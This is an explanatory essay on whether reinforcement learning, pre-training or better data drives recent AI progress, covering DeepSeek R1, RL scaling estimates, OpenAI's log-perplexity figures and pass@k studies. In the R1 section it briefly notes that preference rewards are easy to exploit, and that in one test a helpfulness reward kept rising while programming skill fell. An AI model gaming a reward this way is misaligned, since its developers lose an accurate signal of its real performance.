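The answers also grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. The model began using hundreds and then thousands of tokens on a problem, checking its work and trying other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek says this behaviour emerged by itself, which is broadly right, but at step 8,200 the researchers also doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The model started using "wait" frequently at about the same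 point, after step 8,000. Some of the improvement on the training curve therefore came from more inference, which RL had taught the model to use.

The whole run took about 101,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip), or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of the compute used to pre-train the base model. Adding less than 4% to the compute multiplied the AIME score by five, which is perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence for the view that RL matters most.

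DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages because R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which reduced the AIME score to 59.0%. A round of RL on checkable problems brought the score back up to 74.0%. DeepSeek then had the model generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them and 200,000 other examples, reaching 78.1%. A final round of RL added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It raised the AIME score only to 79.8%, but raised R1's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general replies, from 62.1% to 87.6%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that preference rewards come later because they are easier to exploit, and developers can add them safely only after the model has a solid grounding in reasoning. Even so, DeepSeek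 used the preference rewards for only the last 400 steps. In a separate test, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

Since DeepSeek also sold V3, a conventional chat model made from the same base, it could compare two kinds of post-training.

| Benchmark (%) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
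| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The gains were largest where DeepSeek had plenty of checkable problems. They were small on general knowledge and on software repair, where running the tests took so long that DeepSeek had not applied RL on a large scale. R1-Zero was far worse than V3 at following instructions, which its training did not reward except for use of the markers. We would expect this pattern if RL caused the gains. V3 is not a perfect control, because Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on R1's outputs, but this fine-tuning should have narrowed the gap.

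Memorised questions do not seem to explain the result either. DeepSeek filtered benchmark questions out of its training data, though it concedes the filter would miss paraphrases. But the 2025 AIME took place after R1's training, and R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 on it, compared with 3.3 for V3.

DeepSeek also asked whether more inference could replace the training. On 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Letting GPT-4o vote over 16 answers used more tokens in total than R1 and barely helped. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The comparison is weakened by GPT-4o's different base model and because voting does little when right answers are rare. But it does show that the extra tokens helped much more when the model was trained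 to use them.

The base model still mattered. DeepSeek points out that V3's pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. When DeepSeek tried RL on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, it reached only 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning the same base on R1's outputs gave 72.6%. (Whether RL adds abilities to the base or brings out existing ones is a separate dispute.)

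### What followed

Other developers adopted GRPO and then modified it to fix its problems. One variant, DAPO, keeps the model's answers varied by letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster. It also replaces questions on which all answers earn the same reward. Another variant, GSPO, measures the change in probability over a whole answer instead of token by token. Khatri and colleagues describe several more, most of which were reported on a single model with little evidence about how they would behave with more compute.

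Developers also applied reinforcement learning outside mathematics. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software, rewarding each proposed fix for its similarity to the one human programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model. This reward is quick to compute because it doesn't require running tests, but it gives little credit to a correct fix that looks different from the human one.

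According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If RL is the main source of new capability, the question is how much each tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model.

### The o1 charts and the 10,000-fold estimate

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) measured the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts, which plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute. He estimates that each chart covers an almost exactly 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

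The RL line is roughly half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. A rise from 20% to 80%, which takes 100 times more inference compute, would take 10,000 times more RL compute (100 × 100).

Ord checks this against a later chart from OpenAI's launch of o3. The chart covers about four orders of magnitude of training, three for o1 and one more for o3. Over that range, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, which is close to his prediction. He also finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as his rule implies for a tenfold increase in RL. The ratio is the same between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker evidence because he has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3.

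RL can be a good investment despite its poor returns if it makes up a small share of the training cost. Ord gives an example in which o1's RL cost 1% as much as its pre-training. Increasing the RL tenfold would raise the total training cost by only about 9%, and the benefit would equal that of tripling the tokens in every answer. For a company with many customers, this is a bargain. But once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart in xAI's launch video suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

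Ord then compares RL with the progress between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Earlier estimates equate the gain from one generation with the gain from 1,000 times more inference compute, which by his rule would take a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, that would require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres as large as the original. One reason RL is so inefficient is that it may give the model a single reward after thousands of tokens, while pre-training gives it a target at every token. He estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pre-training does.

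Ord accepts that RL produced impressive gains but denies that it can keep producing them at low cost. Epoch AI doubts the second claim. It objects that the compute axes on the o1 charts have no numbers, that Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of points, and that RL methods have improved since. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small share of training costs. Epoch AI also expects that better and more varied training tasks have made performance rise faster with RL compute.

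The estimate is sensitive to small errors. A rise from 33% to 66% works out to 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a gain of 60 points would take a factor of about 4,300. Ord gets 10,000 by treating the slope as exactly half that of inference. The training method affects the estimate even more. Epoch AI points to an experiment by Khatri and colleagues in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If a frontier developer doubled its slope, the 10,000 would become 100, and RL would match inference. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that such an improvement is possible, but not that OpenAI made one. Ord's rule is a fair description of OpenAI's early reasoning models, but a poor basis for predicting what a million-fold increase would do with methods that nobody has developed yet.

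### Measured scaling laws

Khatri and colleagues provide the numbers that OpenAI removed from its axes, though for smaller models. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters (weights) and mathematics problems. They tracked the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training and fitted it to an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

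Here R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 2,000 hours, about 56% after 20,000 and just under 60% after 200,000. Raising B to 2 would bring it to just under 60% by 20,000 hours, but no value of B would take it past the ceiling.

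The fitted curve predicted later results well. In their largest run, on the 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the rest, up to 100,000. The curve predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual rate levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, had predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%.

They found that the performance ceiling depends on the method. In one early comparison, computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The added precision reduced the effect of small rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them, which had distorted the training signal. In the finished recipe, ScaleRL, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger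 one. Most other choices changed how fast a run approached its ceiling more than the ceiling itself. Methods that looked best on small budgets sometimes lost on large ones, so a laboratory that relies on short experiments can choose a recipe that does worse in a full-scale run.

Increasing the answer limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling, which fits Ord's view that RL's benefits come largely through longer reasoning. The larger Llama 4 Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. The formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, so a run that has reached its ceiling may improve again with a better base model or new problems. The result is therefore not due to RL alone, since what RL can achieve depends heavily on the model it starts from.

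Work from 2026 extends these findings without settling the dispute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs end long before the plateau, and that several groups, including Meta AI, have therefore fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both the line and the curve with a plateau fitted the paper's own data very closely. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, and they were less reliable for coding and planning. Ord's argument involves much larger factors, of 10,000 and a million. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) all follow power laws in RL compute. If this holds for frontier language models, a developer who adjusts these settings as the compute budget grows should do better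 than any curve for a fixed setup predicts.

All these curves also measure success on problems much like those in training. Khatri and colleagues found that the gains carried over to AIME, but they left agents and multi-turn tasks to future work.

### Agent tasks that extra inference could not solve

For agents, supporters of RL can make the bolder claim that scaling RL has made tasks possible that models could not do before with any amount of inference. Epoch AI says this and gives many of METR's tasks as examples, though it agrees with Ord that spending more on inference is often better value when a model can already solve a task.

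A moderate improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can make a long task practical. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 runs. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the agent succeeds on 37% of its runs. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so these numbers exaggerate the difficulty, but R1-Zero also got better at repairing mistakes during RL.

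The same arithmetic creates a problem for RL. At one success in 38,000 runs, a group of 16 attempts would almost always contain only failures, and the agent would learn nothing from them. The developer therefore has to train on shorter or easier tasks, or reward partial progress, and rely on the improvement carrying over to the full task. The claim about agents therefore depends on transfer from tasks the model could already do sometimes.

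Epoch AI does not report an experiment that isolates RL's contribution to this. More reliable steps could also come from better pre-training. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve more tasks within the same token limits, which is consistent with either cause. Epoch AI also observes that models' ability to reason in a single pass, without a chain of thought, has been improving exponentially, and that RL does not seem to be driving this improvement. The argument gives a good reason to expect RL to matter for long tasks, but it doesn't show that RL accounts for most of the progress on them.

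### Whether the timing fits

If RL is the main new source of capability, progress should have sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Taken at face value, that date is five months too early to fit the prediction, because OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024.

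This is less damaging than it sounds, because it is hard to date a bend in a trend precisely. Suppose the earlier pace of about 8 points a year continued until September, when o1 added 3 points at once and the pace rose to 15. Extended backwards, the new line would meet the old one in April, 3/(15 − 8) of a year, or about five months, earlier. An analyst who fitted two connected lines to such data could easily date the change to April even though it happened in September.

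The timing also can't separate the effect of RL from that of inference-time scaling, since o1 brought both to customers on the same day. If the April date is right, however, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration. Models released in the months before o1, such as GPT-4o in May, did not use long chains of thought, so any unusual progress in them must have come from elsewhere, most likely from better pre-training and better data.

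## The view that pre-training and data still drive much of the progress

Better base models are a plausible cause of the progress in mid-2024, but a common account holds that pre-training stalled after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and that progress picked up only when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's releases up to late 2025 fit this account fairly well, but its 2026 releases don't, because OpenAI's own measurements show its base models improving steeply that year.

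### Why pre-training seemed to have stalled

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected reasoning to define 2025 while pre-training ran into diminishing returns, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. This is a weaker claim than saying pre-training has stalled, since models can keep improving for years while returns diminish.

Benchmark results give the stronger claim some support. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. So the frontier moved slowly in the year after GPT-4, before anyone sold reasoning models. Epoch AI also estimates that non-reasoning models progressed by 6 points a year, whereas the record among reasoning models rose more than 13 points in 11 months, from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0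 for GPT-5 in August 2025. But the figure for non-reasoning models probably understates progress in pre-training. Once reasoning training worked, developers had a strong incentive to apply it to their best base models, and any improvement in those models then counted towards the reasoning record.

The most concrete evidence against this view is that GPT-5 likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. This shows where OpenAI thought additional spending would help most. While RL makes up a small part of the training cost, multiplying it is cheap, which is a good reason to delay a larger base model even if pre-training works as well as ever. Epoch AI did not expect OpenAI to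 do the same with GPT-6.

### How log-perplexity works

Benchmarks measure finished products, so they can't show directly whether the underlying base models were improving. OpenAI has long tracked this internally, and in November 2026 it published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The piece plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, along with a further internal model.

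The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is useful because a model cannot have memorised it from the internet. OpenAI has also used its internal code as a test outside the post. Glenn Lockwood quotes members of its GPT-4.5 team calling the codebase their best held-out data and joking that a model is its loss on that code.

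The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with a short sentence. Here is an invented example with two models and one short line of code, "return total / count", where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

| Actual next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln(p) | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln(p) |
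|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| total | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| count | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| **Average (log-perplexity)** | | **0.83** | | **0.66** |

Model B is better only at the last token, and it still assigns the right answer a probability of just 20% there, but its average loss falls by 0.17. Raising the probability of "return" from 0.90 to 0.99 would have lowered the average by only 0.02. Most of the available improvement is therefore in tokens that the model predicts poorly. In code, predicting these tokens often requires understanding what the program is for.

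### What OpenAI's figures show

A log-perplexity of L means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e^(−L), where "typical" means the geometric mean over all positions. The table applies this formula to the values that OpenAI and Microsoft have stated.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
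| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | |
| The model behind OpenAI's mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open research problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

The differences apply at every token, so even small ones compound. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model about three million times (e^15) more likely to produce a given 100-token function exactly as the programmer wrote it.

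The chart supports parts of both accounts. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. The base models began improving again with GPT-5.3. The drop in perplexity from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is huge, and the internal model's perplexity is lower still.

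GPT-4.5 is evidence that pre-training had not stopped working. Its base model scores about as well as that of GPT-5.5, which came much later, so pre-training a larger model did produce a better predictor. OpenAI then went back to base models that predicted about as well as GPT-4's. The flat trend in its base models' predictive performance is therefore at least partly a result of what OpenAI chose to build.

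A flat line can also hide progress in efficiency, because the horizontal axis shows dates, not compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of three a year, which is within the range Bengio and colleagues give, a developer could have matched GPT-4's base model by late 2025 with about a twentieth of its compute. The chart would show no progress, even though the model's lower compute needs would make long chains of thought much more practical. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, without which nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this happened.

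The same problem affects 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the steep improvement to long-term research and investments in compute and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. It doesn't say how much of the improvement came from research and how much from compute, and outsiders can't separate the two because they lack compute estimates for 2026 models.

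Raschka thinks the chart confirms what he had been saying since 2025, that pre-training was "not plateauing, but it's boring". He is clearly right about 2026, but the chart supports him for 2025 only if one counts GPT-4.5 or assumes that OpenAI was making its base models cheaper.

### Problems with the measure

Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits a 1,000-token file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well goes from an average of 0.91 per token to 0.96, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. The change would then hide real progress. According to thezvi, Ord also suspects that the chart's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this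 but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Microsoft's result shows that base models from different companies can be compared. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft compared MAI-2 Base with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same code, using the same tokenizer, and found them roughly level. When tokenizers differ, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides a model's total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens.

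A narrower worry is that the test consists of code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something pre-training researchers typically adjust. Increasing that share should lower a model's log-perplexity on OpenAI's codebase even if the model gets no better at anything else. Pachocki concedes that GPT-2 and GPT-3's ability to predict code was a poor indicator of their general abilities because of what OpenAI had trained them on. Log-perplexity figures for ordinary prose and scientific text would help show how much of the 2026 improvement is general.

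We also don't know how low log-perplexity can go. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as variable names, and no model can predict it with certainty. If the lowest possible value is 0.3, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same drop removed almost half. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the limit, so progress could continue even if the line later flattens.

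The hardest question is how much of the gain in useful ability comes from better prediction. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He sees progress in pre-training as the main source of surprising new abilities, and he describes fine-tuning and RL as ways to elicit them. But a model can improve in several ways at once, and OpenAI has not published a version of this test in which only the base model changed. Thezvi accepts the account of the mathematical results but questions whether the lower log-perplexity caused them. OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

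Pachocki says that writing a chain of thought greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, for example, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their log-perplexity hardly changed. The chart is strong evidence that pre-training is improving again, but much weaker evidence that pre-training is the main cause of recent gains.

### Seven years of recipes crossed with seven years of data

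OpenAI's chart doesn't show why a base model improves. Patel and Han (2026), writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, tried to find out how much of the progress in pre-training came from better data and how much from better ways of building and training the model.

They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the later ones have better optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) and changes to the network's internal design. The 2019 text collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, uses sophisticated filters to select text from scrapes of the whole internet. One common filtering technique is to train a separate model to recognise text that will improve performance.

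Patel and Han then trained the recipes from scratch on the different collections, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They estimated compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with roughly 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens of text. For each combination, they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and data. All runs used the same tokenizer and context length.

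They ranked these models using OLMES, a combination of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use log-perplexity, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. They turned the scores into compute multipliers. If a model trained on the old data needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach some score, and a model trained on the new data reaches it with 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the new data has a multiplier of 12.

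They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains are equivalent to yearly factors of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

The two kinds of improvement also seemed largely independent. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula to the results:

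score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data.

This explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% includes benchmark noise and any interaction between recipe and data, and they ran each combination only once.

But Patel and Han's multipliers for recipe and data, multiplied together, overstate the combined gain. If recipe and data were independent in terms of compute, the combined gain should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Their direct comparison of the full 2019 and 2025 setups found a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over six years. Someone who already had the 2025 data would therefore gain a factor of only about 1.25 from also adopting the 2025 recipe. An additive formula can fit most of a grid well and still be badly wrong in the corner where both ingredients are newest, which matters most to a developer today. The finding that data mattered more still holds, but the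 exact ratio of 3.24 to 1 shouldn't carry much weight.

Some individual results were odd too. The NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that material like this does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A collection tends to do well on a benchmark when their vocabularies are similar, so tests of coding or problem-solving would probably have ranked the data differently.

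### Whether the result holds for large models

The largest of these runs used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the 10²⁴-FLOP models that Ruiloba Portilla compared. Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance may differ at the frontier.

They think the main achievement of model research was to make large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Techniques that prevent these problems may do nothing for a small model, which never had them, so the experiment doesn't measure most of the techniques' value. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the network, so a developer can enlarge the model without a matching increase in computation.

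Data quality may also matter less at scale. A small model has little capacity, so useless text takes up room that better text could use, while a large model may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens has to repeat it many times. Patel and Han say this works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. Frontier developers need especially large datasets because they train models on up to 100 times more data than would be best for training efficiency alone. This lets them use smaller models, which are cheaper to run for customers and for generating attempts in RL.

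However, larger training runs should favour newer data in one way, because they need more text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough to train without repetition, so its small size hardly matters. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would have required repeating OpenWebText more than 1,600 times. Better data at the frontier means more usable text as well as cleaner text, and the experiment mainly tested the effect of cleaner text.

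One way to test for these effects is to check whether small runs predict the results of larger ones. *DataDecide* (2025) does this for training data by measuring how often the data set that produces the better small model also produces the better model at one billion parameters. Extending the grid of recipes and collections in the same way would show whether the advantage of data grows or shrinks with scale, though one billion parameters is far from the frontier.

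Even if better data caused most of the past progress in pre-training, developers may not be able to repeat that progress. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed archive. Further gains may depend on synthetic data, which they did not test. On the other hand, Ryan Greenblatt told them that choosing better data looks like work that AI researchers could automate, since it largely consists of training models on different mixtures and comparing them.

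Patel and Han credit RL with so much of the improvement since 2024 that they think the pace of pre-training matters less than other questions about where AI is heading. They don't present their result as evidence against the case for RL.

### Where gains in pre-training efficiency come from

The combined improvement of a factor of 1.57 a year is much lower than an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who put the efficiency gain from better pre-training software at a factor of 3 a year. Over six years, the earlier estimate compounds to a factor of about 730, and the lower one to about 15. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because 1.57 falls within Ho and colleagues' 95% range of 1.5 to 64.

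Ho has suggested two explanations for fast progress, both quoted by Patel and Han. One is that better data accounts for most of it, which Patel and Han's experiment supports for small models. The other is that a few algorithmic changes become more valuable as compute increases. A new design might save nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP but reduce the necessary compute tenfold at 10²⁵. It would then look useless in small experiments but responsible for most of the progress in a comparison of frontier models. This second explanation would account for much of the gap between 15 and 730, but runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP or less cannot test it.

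It would also mean that the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate. If a method only helps much in large runs, a developer needs both the method and more chips to gain much.

Developers can also make training cheaper by getting more work out of their chips, which a multiplier counted in FLOP doesn't measure. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, disputes an estimate that such improvements had made training up to 20 times more efficient. It puts the gain at about a factor of 2, because large training runs still use much the same fraction of their chips' peak speed as before. That correction seems fair, but larger clusters lose more time on communication between chips, so developers may have needed many improvements just to keep the fraction from falling. This fits Patel and Han's view that much of the research went into making scale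 usable.

### Reasoning without a chain of thought

Another kind of evidence is what a model can do before it writes anything. To produce a token, the network passes the text through its layers once, in a forward pass. The number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning fit into that pass. For example, a model asked what year an opera's composer was born can use a chain of thought to name the composer first and then recall the year. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps internally.

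Epoch AI sees this ability growing exponentially but says that RL does not appear to drive the growth, and that scaling up RL does not seem to help models do more steps in each pass. This makes sense because RL for reasoning usually rewards the final answer after a long chain of thought, and a model that can always write down another step gains little from doing more of the work internally.

The trend could help explain McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models do better than older ones at equal token budgets. If a solution takes 6,000 small steps, a model that completes two steps per token needs 3,000 tokens, and one that completes three needs 2,000. The second model gets further within any fixed budget, and someone who looked only at its final score might credit RL. Epoch AI adds that longer reasoning within each pass may require larger models, which cost more per token, so costs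 would fall less than token counts.

Epoch AI makes this observation only in a note, and even if RL is not the cause, pre-training is not the only other candidate. Developers also use mid-training on worked solutions and distillation from reasoning models, and either could teach a model to do in one pass what used to take several. These alternatives deserve some weight because, when Epoch AI wrote the note in February 2026, OpenAI's base models had barely improved on GPT-4's log-perplexity for almost three years. If single-pass reasoning at OpenAI grew exponentially over that period, most of the growth must have come from something not reflected in log-perplexity, the company's main measure of pre-training.

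## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

If reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could never solve, the gain is due to RL. But if the base model could already solve them once in a hundred tries, RL has only made it reliable, and part of the gain is due to pre-training. Pachocki takes this second view when he describes RL as a way to elicit abilities.

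The answer also affects forecasts. If RL only brings out existing abilities, its gains should stop once a model does reliably what its base model could do occasionally, and further progress will need a better base model. If RL adds abilities, its gains can continue past that point.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that a model with an ability should show it at least once in many attempts, so they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models and their RL-trained versions. Most of the mathematics experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

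The RL versions solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. But the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook the RL versions somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, including all 19 that its RL version solved.

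Yue and colleagues conclude that RL helps a model find solutions its base model could already reach, but narrows the range of problems the model can solve at all. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
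|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. This can happen when RL makes the model nearly always try an approach that works on other problems. Suppose this cuts its chance of solving one hard problem from 1% to 0.1% per attempt. Pass@1 on that problem falls by only 0.9 points, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

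The table also suggests a less general reason for the narrowing, which is that the model was probably overfitting. By step 450 it had seen each training problem about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the new ones. A run with more varied problems might have narrowed less. There was hardly any narrowing early in training. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems, and all six did on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 competition problems.

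The runs were also small. The 450 steps produced about 460,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model, and they suggest that better exploration or agent tasks with many turns might change the result.

### Lucky guesses, and what it means to have an ability

A base model's success at large k could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random, with no ability to do mathematics, would find the right answer to about 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts.

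Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. After they removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, the base model had solved seven such problems. They found at least one sound solution for five, found none for one, and could not decide about the last. The RL version had sound solutions for four of its six. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had sound solutions for 24 of 25 problems and the RL version for 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests by accident. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although six or seven AIME problems is a very small sample.

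It is harder to say whether a model has an ability that appears once in 256 attempts. Given enough attempts, random typing would produce every proof. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that they use practical numbers of attempts. The answer still depends on how many attempts the test allows. In the earlier example, training raised an agent's success rate on a 100-step task from one run in 38,000 to 37%. That would count as a new ability if the test allowed 256 attempts, but as an existing one if it allowed a million.

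The comparison also depends on the starting model. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues used a true base model, but in programming they started from models that already had post-training, one of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The programming experiments therefore show what RL adds to earlier post-training rather than to pre-training alone.

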